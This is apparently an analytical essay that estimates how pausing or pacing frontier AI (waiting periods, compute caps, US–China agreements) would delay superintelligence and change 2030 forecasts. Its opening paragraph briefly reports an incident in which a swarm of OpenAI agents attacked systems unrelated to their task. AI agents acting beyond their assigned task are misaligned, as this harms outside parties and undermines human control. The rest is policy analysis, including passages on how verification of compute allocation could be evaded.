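The panel thought a longer slowdown would probably require government action, because getting every company near the frontier to cooperate is much harder than persuading one or two. It thought government action was more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. Events so far fit that view. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, and the incident helped to bring about voluntary steps but no law. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for supporting pacing. A more harmful incident might lead to stronger action, though it could also lead to narrow security rules that don't restrict training.

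The forecasters also thought that state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. The states' chances depend partly on federal preemption, a federal law that stops states from passing their own. Amodei opposes broad preemption, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states must stay free to regulate frontier AI. A federal law that set weak standards and overrode the states could make a slowdown less likely than no federal law would.

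It is hard to say how much weight the 19% deserves. General forecasters are usually good at predicting near-term politics, and much of the question is political. But their answers can't be scored properly, because nobody will ever observe when TED-AI would have arrived without pacing. General forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress, which could bias their forecasts of pacing in either direction. They may overestimate how long governments have to act, which would make 19% too high, or underestimate how frightening AI will become and therefore how much pressure governments will face, which would make it too low. Oscar suggests that 19% may also be too low because a short pause could give people time to organise a longer one.

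Most other forecasts are about events that are more likely than a pause. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance of a safety restriction by 2030, but this covers restrictions on releasing AI systems, not on training them, so it is much too high to use as the probability of a pause. The forced delay of GPT-5.6 already came close to a restriction on release.

### What campaigning adds

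The chance of a slowdown is not the effect of a campaign, because some slowing would happen anyway. The effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of the campaign = P(slowdown if people campaign) − P(slowdown if they don't)

The timing of past slowdowns suggests that the second probability is well above zero. OpenAI's July pause began eight days before the Pacing the Frontier letter appeared, and its pauses in July and September both followed failures inside the company. The federal restrictions on Anthropic's models, which came from export controls, also preceded the letter. Anthropic's waiting period looks more like a result of the campaign, since Amodei presents it as a first step towards the laws he wants. But he had signed the letter, and Sam Altman says OpenAI helped to shape its wording. When the people running the companies are also campaigners, it is hard to tell whether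 the campaign changed their minds or publicized decisions they had already made.

The next table shows the calculation with invented numbers, chosen so that the total with campaigning matches the panel's 19%. It separates futures with a catastrophe caused by AI from those without one, because a catastrophe would make a slowdown much more likely whatever campaigners did.

| | Chance | Year-long slowdown with campaigning | Without campaigning |
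|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe first | 25% | 45% | 40% |
| It doesn't | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall | 100% | 19% | 14% |

Here all the campaigns together raise the chance of a year-long slowdown by 5 percentage points, about a quarter of the total chance. A single group deciding whether to hire more staff needs to know the effect of its own additional work, which is smaller still.

Comparing futures with large and small campaigns would misstate the effect of campaigning on the chance of a slowdown, because the same events cause both campaigns and slowdowns. Suppose campaigning has no effect, so the chance of a slowdown is 45% after a catastrophe and 10% otherwise. Suppose also that campaigns grow large after 90% of catastrophes but in only 30% of other futures. A slowdown then happens in 28% of the futures with a large campaign and 12% of those with a small one. The 16-point gap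 comes entirely from the catastrophes. A forecaster who asks a panel for "the chance of a pause if the campaign grows" will get an answer with the same flaw. A better question is what would change if the campaigners stopped work tomorrow and everything else stayed the same.

Campaigns can also make a pause less likely. If voters came to see a pause as one party's cause, the other party might block measures it would otherwise have accepted, and opponents of regulation at the companies might push harder for preemption. The September poll is somewhat reassuring, because majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast. But Democrats were already 22 points more likely than Republicans to think so, and the main bill to stop superintelligence comes from two leading progressives.

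## How much delay each kind of pause would cause

A one-year pause would delay superintelligence by a year only if all work towards it stopped, developers never made up the lost time and no rival carried on. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks meets none of these conditions. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days.

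### What stops and what continues

A measure can slow AI progress by cutting one of its inputs or by making companies use those inputs less efficiently. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list training compute, experiment compute and labour, whether human or automated, as inputs. Cutting one leaves the others free:

| What the measure restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|
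| Large training runs | Experiments, work on algorithms, better use of existing models, chip purchases |
| Computing power for experiments | Theory, small tests, training with known methods |
| Use of new models for research | Training of newer models, and research by people and older models |
| Chip production | All work on existing chips |
| Research on algorithms | Larger training runs with known methods |

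A measure may also fail to delay AI if it takes computing power from something other than capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends about 66% of its computing power on making AI more capable and about 19% on serving customers. If a law required more safety research, the company could use computing power that had been serving customers and leave capabilities research untouched. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows in an economic model that this shift leaves the date of every capability unchanged. In one version of the model, the shift still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, so a measure can make AI safer without changing a forecast for 2030.

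### A formula for net delay

The simplest estimate of a delay needs three numbers:

net delay = L × s − C

The net delay from a measure is L × s − C, where L is how long the measure lasts, s is the share of normal progress it stops, and C is the time developers later recover by going faster than they otherwise would have. A 12-month pause that stops half of progress loses 12 × 0.5 = 6 months. If developers recover a third of that, the net delay is 4 months.

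| Share of progress stopped for 12 months | Nothing recovered | A third recovered | Two thirds recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Half | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 1.2 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

If the measure is still in force when the milestone is reached, there is no time to catch up, and L includes the delay itself. Work that would take T months at full speed then takes T / (1 − s) months. If the measure stops half of progress (s = 0.5), a milestone one year away at full speed would take two years to reach, a delay of 12 months.

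### The published estimates

Four estimates cover measures that companies have announced or researchers have proposed. The first is from Lifland, the next two are from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the last is from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One training delay of six weeks | 2–3 days (median) | Dangerous capabilities |
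| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

The estimated delay from a two-week wait is more than ten times that from a six-week training delay, mainly because the wait is assumed to apply to every new model throughout takeoff, the period of fast progress when AI does most of the research. The training delay happens only once. A single two-week wait would cause at most 14 days of delay.

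During the training delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting with their best existing models and use what they discover in the January run, so they lose little except a few weeks' use of the next model. The wait, by contrast, directly restricts the AI that does the research, so it weakens the feedback loop each time a better model appears.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimate also covers only that delay, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company down more.

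Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, but a company can fall six weeks behind a rival without delaying the first superintelligence.

### How a short wait adds up

During a wait, research continues with the best model that has already completed its own wait. Gould and Bostock say their estimates are modest because that model is only slightly behind the newest one. But this small loss recurs every day the rule is in force.

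As a rough illustration, assume that model improvements double the speed of research every 90 days. Research with a 14-day-old model is then about 10% slower than with the newest model, because 2^(−14/90) is 0.90, and loses 37 days of progress over a year. With a 60-day-old model, research is 37% slower and loses 135 days. The 90-day doubling time is made up to match the published 37 days, but it also comes close to the published 126 days for the 60-day wait.

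The example also shows why longer waits have diminishing returns. In the published estimates, a 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait but causes only 3.4 times as much delay. This is because a wait can stop at most 100% of the research, and because two models trained 60 days apart are more alike when progress is slower.

The same wait delays later milestones more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about 2 weeks and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by about 4 weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about 2 months for SAR and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI. All four estimates are medians of wide distributions. As AI improves faster, a model of a given age falls further behind the newest one, so the same wait causes a longer delay.

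Häggström made a simpler calculation without the AI Futures Project's model. If AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control, a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait. Häggström thinks six may be far too many. With three generations, the limit would be 42 days, only five more than the published estimate of 37.

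Small changes to the rule could matter as much as the length of the wait. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, which would stop small steps from adding up unnoticed.

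Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form wouldn't come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

### Compute caps

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that caps differ from waiting periods mainly in timing. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when models are improving quickly. A freeze, which permanently bars models above a set level from doing AI research, works like a waiting period that keeps getting longer. The post slightly favours caps but recommends combining them with waiting periods if politics allows.

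A simple formula gives a rough check on the estimate of a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version of the Cobb–Douglas function in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Cutting the share of compute from 66% to 15% then leaves research at (15/66)^0.45, or 51%, of its former speed. The table applies the same calculation to other caps, for a milestone that would be a year away at full speed:

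| Cap on capabilities research | Research speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 9 months |
| 15% | 51% | 11 months |
| 10% | 43% | 16 months |
| 5% | 31% | 26 months |

The 5% row corresponds to an August proposal by Lifland and colleagues that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish.

These estimates leave out two effects that work in opposite directions. AI systems that do research also run on the capped chips, so the cap would reduce research labour too. If both inputs fell by the same proportion, a 15% cap would cut research to 23% of its former speed and cause a delay of more than three years. But a company with fewer chips would drop its least useful experiments first, so its research would slow less than the formula implies. The published estimate of a one-year delay is plausible,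 but the true delay could easily be half or twice as long.

A cap also has less effect the later it starts. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, would combine a cap with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027, but it does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", but worry that it would start too late. Kokotajlo's median date for a SAR is now May 2027. If a SAR were due in mid-May, a 15% cap would delay it by about four months if the cap started in January, and by about six weeks if it started in April.

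### One model behind all the estimates

The four published estimates all use versions of the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock ran the latest version, and the other estimates come from the project itself. The estimates are useful for comparing measures, but because they share a model, their agreement isn't independent evidence that any of them is right. METR's later finding at Anthropic was also very unlikely under the August version of the model.

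The estimates are most likely to be wrong about how much AI labour contributes to progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, holding back new models would cause less delay than the estimates suggest, and capping research compute would cause more. If METR is right, waiting periods should cause about as much delay as the model predicts, or more if AI takes over more of the research than expected.

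### Stockpiled chips and catch-up

During a pause on training and research, factories can keep making chips, and companies can keep buying them. When the pause ends, the companies have more computing power than when it began and can do the postponed work faster.

If a company's computing power triples every year, including during a 12-month pause in all research, then research restarts 1.6 times as fast as it was when it stopped. This assumes Tadepalli's exponent and a fixed amount of labour. A milestone that was one year away when the pause began arrives 8 months late rather than 12. One that was two years away arrives only about 5 months late, because there is more time to catch up. The tripling is an invented figure, but any growth in the stock of chips would also shorten the delay.

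Stopping chip production prevents this catch-up but by itself causes little delay at first. On the same assumptions, a year without new chips would delay progress by about 2.5 months during that year, since research would continue on existing chips.

Algorithmic improvements can accumulate in the same way if a pause covers only training. annawang designed the waiting period to let companies keep training new versions, partly to avoid this "algorithmic overhang". A pause that also stopped work on algorithms would leave fewer unused improvements to apply when it ended, but it would be much harder to enforce.

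The AI winter that wolajacy expects after a pause would instead make the delay longer than the pause itself. With little new investment, AI would advance only as chips gradually improved, so C in the formula would be negative. If research ran at half its old speed after a 12-month pause, a milestone that had been a year away would arrive two years late rather than one.

Whether investors would leave during a pause probably depends on what they expect. They have little reason to leave if the pause has a fixed end and companies can still sell their existing models. An indefinite pause, or one that starts when companies are deep in debt, could do lasting damage to funding.

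A slowdown could also cause less delay than the formula predicts, because working at full speed causes setbacks too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, the net delay would be smaller. This argument works better for mild pacing than for a long halt, since no company has lost close to a year to such setbacks.

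### Rivals outside the pause

A pause that covers only some developers can delay the first superintelligence only until the fastest of the others would build it. If Anthropic alone adopted a long waiting period, the delay could be no longer than its lead over OpenAI or Google, and if one of them was already ahead, there might be no delay.

The delay from a US-wide pause depends on how quickly China would catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause. Amodei, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, says that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause agreed between the two countries would cause a longer delay, but Scher and colleagues expected the next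 closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years unless the agreement applied worldwide.

But building superintelligence would take more than catching up with today's US models. Parrack argues that the main US advantage is computing power, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. The leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese company, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI.

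This difference could raise the limit considerably. Suppose a US company is a year away from superintelligence and a Chinese company is six months behind. At equal speed, the Chinese company would finish in 18 months, so even an endless US pause would delay superintelligence by only 6 months. If the Chinese company's research takes 1.9 times as long after it reaches the current US level, it would need about 29 months (6 + 12 × 1.9), and the limit would rise to about 17 months. The US advantage would shrink if China pooled the chips of several companies or if US export controls failed, and Parrack considers both objections.

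Chinese companies can also catch up faster by training their models on the outputs of US ones (distillation) or by stealing model weights and research ideas. Parrack warns that theft could erase much or all of the US lead overnight. In the example, a Chinese company that stole the best US model on the first day of a pause would save six months, which would lower the limit from 17 months to 11.

But a country that depends on copying also slows down when there is nothing new to copy. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that much of China's progress comes from following US progress closely, so the US lead is longer than it looks. Once China caught up, it would have to make every further advance itself.

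Both effects are probably real. Copying would help China most in the first months of a US pause, while a lack of new US advances would slow it down afterwards. A long US pause would therefore delay the first superintelligence by more than the usual estimates of the US lead suggest, provided that US companies protect what they already have. But Westover notes that a company's discoveries can be stolen even if it never deploys a dangerous model, and that AI companies' current defences could not keep out a determined state.

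A waiting period that restricts only a company's own use of a new model still lets customers use it at once. Chinese developers could then distil the model and use the results in their own research while its makers still had to work with an older one. elifland and romeo distinguish these internal-only waits from "uniform" ones, which also delay release to customers. A uniform wait would give rivals less to copy but cost companies more revenue.

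### Secret projects and compute thresholds

Many rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

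Sixteen H100s, each running at half its maximum speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed, a secret six-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 13,000 H100s, costing around $400 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A government could afford that, but it would have to hide the purchases, the electricity use and the staff. Scher and colleagues rely on this being difficult, arguing that AI chips are specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain, and that inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help to find hidden chips.

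Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The hidden cluster would need about 1,400 chips instead of 13,000. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of such progress, or one year if AI doubled the pace of progress.

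Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, and to let negotiators change the thresholds over time. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because developing a useful idea may take only a few people and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI or in how developers build it could make their proposed agreement less effective.

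This problem has already come up in California, where SB 27's cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model below that limit would beat the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. The company could then do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the limit.

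Even a cap without such an exemption needs someone to check how companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full version of the proposal for a cap, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors.

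If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research. By the formula above, the delay to a milestone a year away would fall from 11 months to about 8. Outside contractors could reduce the delay further. SB 27 would let start-ups do AI research with the largest developers' newest models without a wait. That research wouldn't count towards those developers' caps, but its results could still reach them. The bill requires independent checks of how companies divide their computing power only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

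## Calculating the 2030 probability under a pause campaign

If a pause delays superintelligence by 12 months, it will exist by the end of 2030 only if it would otherwise have existed by the end of 2029. To allow for a pause, a forecaster therefore reads the no-slowdown curve F at an earlier date for each possible delay d, and weights each reading by the chance of that delay:

P(ASI by 2030) = sum over d of P(delay = d) × F(end of 2030 − d)

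This example uses an invented no-slowdown forecast in which F is 40% at the end of 2027, 60% at the end of 2028, 70% at the end of 2029, 73% in mid-2030 and 76% at the end of 2030, and rises linearly between those dates. Its median is mid-2028, a little later than the early 2028 that Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests for superintelligence without a slowdown. The delays and their probabilities are also invented, except that the probabilities of the two longest delays add up to 19%, the Swift Centre panel's figure for a delay of a year or more.

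| Delay | Chance | Date at which to read F | F | Chance × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | End of 2030 | 76% | 34.2% |
| 6 months | 36% | Mid-2030 | 73% | 26.3% |
| 12 months | 12% | End of 2029 | 70% | 8.4% |
| 24 months | 7% | End of 2028 | 60% | 4.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | 73.1% |

The 2030 probability under a pause campaign is about 73%, only 3 points below the no-slowdown figure. As a quick check, the probability rises by half a point a month during 2030, so the average delay of 5.3 months should lower it by about 2.6 points. The same rate can be used to convert published delay estimates into percentage points. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of 126 days, which would lower the 2030 probability by about 2 points. Their estimate for a 14-day wait is 37 days, which would lower it by 0.6 points.

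The result depends a good deal on the length of the longest delays. The panel's last threshold was "at least 24 months", and the example treats every such delay as exactly 24 months. If these delays, which have a 7% probability, lasted five years instead, F would be zero for them and the result would drop to 69%. The 6-month and 12-month delays are together nearly seven times as likely, but they lower the result by less than 2 points.

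### A durable halt and the campaign's own effect

Now add a 10% chance of a durable halt, one that lasts past 2030. It leaves a tenth of the 73% risk, perhaps because a secret project succeeds. In the other 90% of cases the delays in the table apply:

0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 7.3% = 66.5%, or about 67%

The 10% chance of a halt lowers the probability by more than twice as much as all the delays in the table.

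The campaign's own effect is smaller, because some chance of a halt would exist without it. Suppose campaigning raised the chance from 6% to 10% and changed nothing else:

effect = (10% − 6%) × (73.1% − 7.3%) = 2.6 percentage points

For comparison, suppose a campaign raised the chance of a one-year delay by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier example. A one-year delay lowers the 2030 probability from 76% to 70%, so the campaign would lower it by 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 points. Each percentage point of added chance of a durable halt lowers the 2030 probability about eleven times as much as the same increase in the chance of a one-year delay. A one-year delay could still be very valuable if safety researchers used it well, so the change in the 2030 probability is a poor measure of whether a campaign was worthwhile.

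A halt must also start almost immediately to leave only a tenth of the risk. On this curve, superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so a halt that began then could reduce only the remaining 36 points of risk. The risk under that halt would be 40% + 0.1 × 36%, or about 44%. With a 10% chance of that later halt, the overall probability would be 70% instead of 67%, and the campaign's effect would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.2.

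Scher and colleagues' draft agreement suggests another reason some risk would remain. They warn that if algorithms keep improving at the current rate, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors need to monitor will shrink by a factor of three every year. Their limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years. A halt that covers only hardware would therefore leak more over time, and a tenth may be too low for one that has to last until 2030.

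### The median date and the 2030 probability

The delays in the first table, without the durable halt, have much larger effects on earlier dates:

| Date | F without a slowdown | With the delays | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Mid-2028 | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| End of 2028 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| End of 2029 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| End of 2030 | 76% | 73% | 3 points |

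The campaign moves the median arrival date by six months, from mid-2028 to the start of 2029, but hardly changes the 2030 probability. Most of the probability on this curve falls before 2029, and even a two-year delay to those arrivals would leave them within the 2030 deadline. Only arrivals due in 2029 or 2030 can be delayed beyond it, and they make up just 16 percentage points of the total. The campaign would therefore look almost useless if a forecaster reported only the 2030 probability, and quite effective if they reported only the median.

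The same delays reduce the 2030 probability more when the baseline forecast is later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model that forecasts TED-AI in February 2029 without any pacing. The model separates two research skills. The first is finding small-scale results that still hold at large scale, which AI can practise because the answer is measurable. The second is judging whether a good measurement reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check. For each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model assumes AI improves by 3 standard deviations at the first skill and 0.5 at the second. Setting both rates to 3 brings the TED-AI forecast forward to June 2027.

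A forecaster who finds the slower version convincing might have a curve like the one in the last row of this table. The middle row is the invented forecast from the discussion of medians and modes.

| Baseline | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2030 | End of 2030 | With the delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Middle | 28% | 40% | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| Late | 15% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 51% |

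The late curve's 2030 probability falls by 9 points, three times as much as the early curve's, because the late curve is steepest just before the deadline. People who agree about pauses but use different curves can therefore disagree about how much a pause lowers the 2030 probability.

### The shift of 7 to 9 months

In December 2026 Oscar did a similar calculation for TED-AI and found that deliberate pacing delays the median date by 7 to 9 months. Oscar started with the August runs of the AI Futures Model, using one distribution for each forecaster, and shifted each distribution to match that forecaster's November median and probability for the end of 2027. Oscar then added a delay drawn at random from the panel's pooled forecast. Interpolating between the panel's thresholds gave a mean delay of about 8 months and a median of about 4.

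A median delay of 4 months moves the median date by 7 to 9 months because medians cannot simply be added, and long delays affect the median date more than their number suggests. When a curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, as these probably do, the median date moves by at least the mean delay. In the earlier example, the mean delay is 5.3 months and the median date moves by 6.

The estimate is Oscar's own, and the AI Futures Project has not endorsed it. It assumes that pacing is equally likely whatever the timeline, and that the November forecasts don't already include some of the panel's delay, though they may. Matching the distribution at two points also leaves the rest of its shape as it was in August, before METR's report, when the AI Futures Project felt "somewhat more confident" in its model than before. This should have little effect on the median, but it could distort anything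 read from the later part of the curve.

Oscar also gives an example in which pacing might lower the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 from about 80% to about 60%. This drop is far larger than 3 points, mainly because the forecasters put so much of their probability in 2027 and 2028 that a delay of a few months would move much of it past the end of 2028.

Simply subtracting 8 months from a superintelligence forecast is a mistake because a single shift leaves out the long delays that matter most for 2030. Here, it means reading F at the end of April 2030, which gives 72%. The version with a 7% chance of a five-year delay has almost the same mean delay, 7.8 months, but gives 69%.

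A measure that delays TED-AI may also delay superintelligence by longer. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait delays TED-AI by about 28 days and superintelligence by 37 days, which is 1.3 times as long. If every delay in the example grew by that factor, the 2030 probability would be 71% instead of 73%. The factor comes from one measure in one model, and it could be larger if governments tightened the rules once TED-AI existed.

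### Conditional and causal forecasts

The question "how likely is superintelligence by 2030 if there is a pause?" can mean either a conditional or a causal forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of superintelligence in the futures where a pause happens, while a causal forecast gives the probability if somebody imposed a pause and left everything before it unchanged. Estimating a campaign's effect requires a causal forecast, but most panels and markets use conditional questions.

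Alexander illustrates the difference with an election. Someone in 2025 might ask whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. This doesn't mean a Democratic victory would harm the economy.

Pauses have the same problem. Amodei gave the rapid progress since the summer as the first reason for the September call to slow down. If alarming progress makes people pause, superintelligence is more likely to have been close in futures with a pause than in futures without one.

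The opposite can also happen, because slow progress leaves more time to legislate. Oscar expects this effect to be stronger, though the calculation of the 7-to-9-month shift leaves out both effects.

An invented example shows the effect of each kind of dependence. Progress is fast in 60% of futures, where the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 95% without a pause and 90% with a one-year pause. In the other 40% of futures, the chances are 47.5% and 40%. The overall chance of a pause is always 20%.

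| | Pause likelier when progress is fast | No connection | Pause likelier when progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause if progress is fast | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a pause if progress is slow | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| ASI by 2030 in futures with a pause | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| ASI by 2030 in futures without one | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| ASI by 2030 in all futures | 75% | 75% | 75% |

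In the first column, superintelligence is 13 points *more* likely in futures with a pause, although a pause makes it less likely whether progress is fast or slow. In the last column the pause seems to prevent far more than it does. The causal forecast is the same in all three. It weights fast and slow futures by how common they are overall, and not by how common they are among futures with a pause:

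P(ASI by 2030 if somebody imposes a pause) = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

Without a pause the same weights give 76%, so the true effect is 6 points.

The bottom row barely changes, so for a one-year pause the dependence matters mainly when interpreting a conditional forecast. For a durable halt, it also affects the total. If a halt cuts the risk to a tenth of its original level and the overall chance of a halt is still 20%, the total is 60% when halts come mostly with fast progress and 65% when they come mostly with slow progress.

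Both kinds of dependence may be real for different measures. Companies can react to alarming progress within weeks, but the pauses they adopt tend to be short. Laws and treaties take longer and could cause longer delays. Delays change the 2030 probability only in futures where superintelligence was due in 2029 or 2030, because if it was due earlier it would still arrive before the deadline. These later futures also leave the most time to legislate, and a president who supports a pause might be in office by then. If delays of 12 and 24 months were twice as likely in these futures as in the first table, at 24% and 14%, the 2030 probability would fall by nearly 5 points instead of 3.

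Causal forecasts are hard to elicit because people tend to treat a condition as evidence about the world. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, ten superforecasters gave a median 8% chance that effective compute would start growing at least three times as fast before 2029. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they raised this to 18%. Eight specialists barely changed their forecast, from 20% to 20.5%. The sample is tiny, but the superforecasters' change was sensible because they would learn a lot about AI from such a result. People told to suppose that Congress had halted AI training would probably also infer that something alarming had happened.

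One remedy is to ask many conditional questions and combine the answers, which Alexander reports is roughly what forecasting experts consider a causal forecast to be. The forecaster splits the possible futures by every factor that affects both the pause and the arrival date, then compares futures that differ only in whether there is a pause. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. Each factor's value must be fixed before the pause begins. Splitting the futures by how capable AI is in 2029, for instance, would remove part of the effect the forecaster wants to measure, because the pause could change that capability.

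It is unclear how well AI systems can do this. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. At least one forecasting company already combines conditional forecasts in roughly this way, but no study has measured how well the method works.

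Markets have a further problem if their forecasts of each option's result decide the policy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward traders for misreporting what they believe. Choosing partly at random, with some chance for every option, can fix this. It would also break the link between alarming progress and a pause, but a legislature is unlikely to decide on a pause this way.

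### Counting a slowdown only once

The delay formula works only if F is a forecast that assumes no slowdown. The November figures from Lifland and colleagues assume this, but LEAP's AGI dates and the Metaculus forecasts probably don't. Applying the delays to an unconditional forecast counts slowdowns twice, because it already allows for them. In the example, a second round of delays lowers the 73% to 69%. Applying the 10% chance of a durable halt twice as well lowers the final answer from 67% to 57%.

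When some forecasts assume no slowdown and others are unconditional, the safest approach is to put them all on the same basis before pooling. A forecaster can guess how much slowdown the unconditional forecasts include, remove it, pool all the forecasts, and then apply the delays once. If that guess is too hard to make, the forecaster can instead adjust only the no-slowdown forecasts and pool the results with the unconditional ones.

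Delays can also overlap. The panel's forecast covers any deliberate pacing, including Anthropic's waiting period and whatever governments might do after a catastrophe, so adding separate delays for these would count them twice. The durable halt overlaps with the forecast too, because it would count as a delay of at least 24 months. Combining a 10% chance of a halt with the 7% in the first table gives about a 16% chance of such delays, slightly above the 3–15% that the panel's answers imply. To stay within the panel's figures, a forecaster could treat 4 of the 7 points as durable halts and 3 as two-year delays, which would give a 2030 probability of 71% instead of 67%.

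Pacing already under way matters less. If the November baseline includes one month of delay, subtracting a month from every delay in the first table raises the 2030 probability by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Conditions that should change the estimate

The sizes in this table come from the illustrative curve and are meant for comparing conditions. The starting probability is 76% with no slowdown, 73% with the delays, and 67% with both the delays and the durable halt. The campaign rows start from 67%.

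| Condition | Direction | Rough size | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding compute cap from early 2027 | Down | 76% to 60–70% | Auditors confirm that companies use fewer chips for capabilities research |
| Verified US–China agreement from the end of 2027 that holds | Sharply down | 76% to 44% | Both countries declare their chips and let inspectors into data centres |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Usually down | 73% to 67–71% | An emergency order stops training as well as releases |
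| One company pauses alone | Slightly down | Less than 2 points | Rivals match the company's best model within months |
| A country defects from the agreement after a year | Back up | 44% to 70–75% | Undeclared chips, unexplained electricity use, inspectors turned away |
| The agreement expires after 19 months | Back up | 44% to 64–74% | No talks on renewal while chip purchases continue |
| The campaign fails | Slightly up | 67% to 69% | Bills lapse and companies drop voluntary limits |
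| The campaign provokes acceleration | Up | 67% to 73% | Companies bring training runs forward, and Congress overrides state laws |

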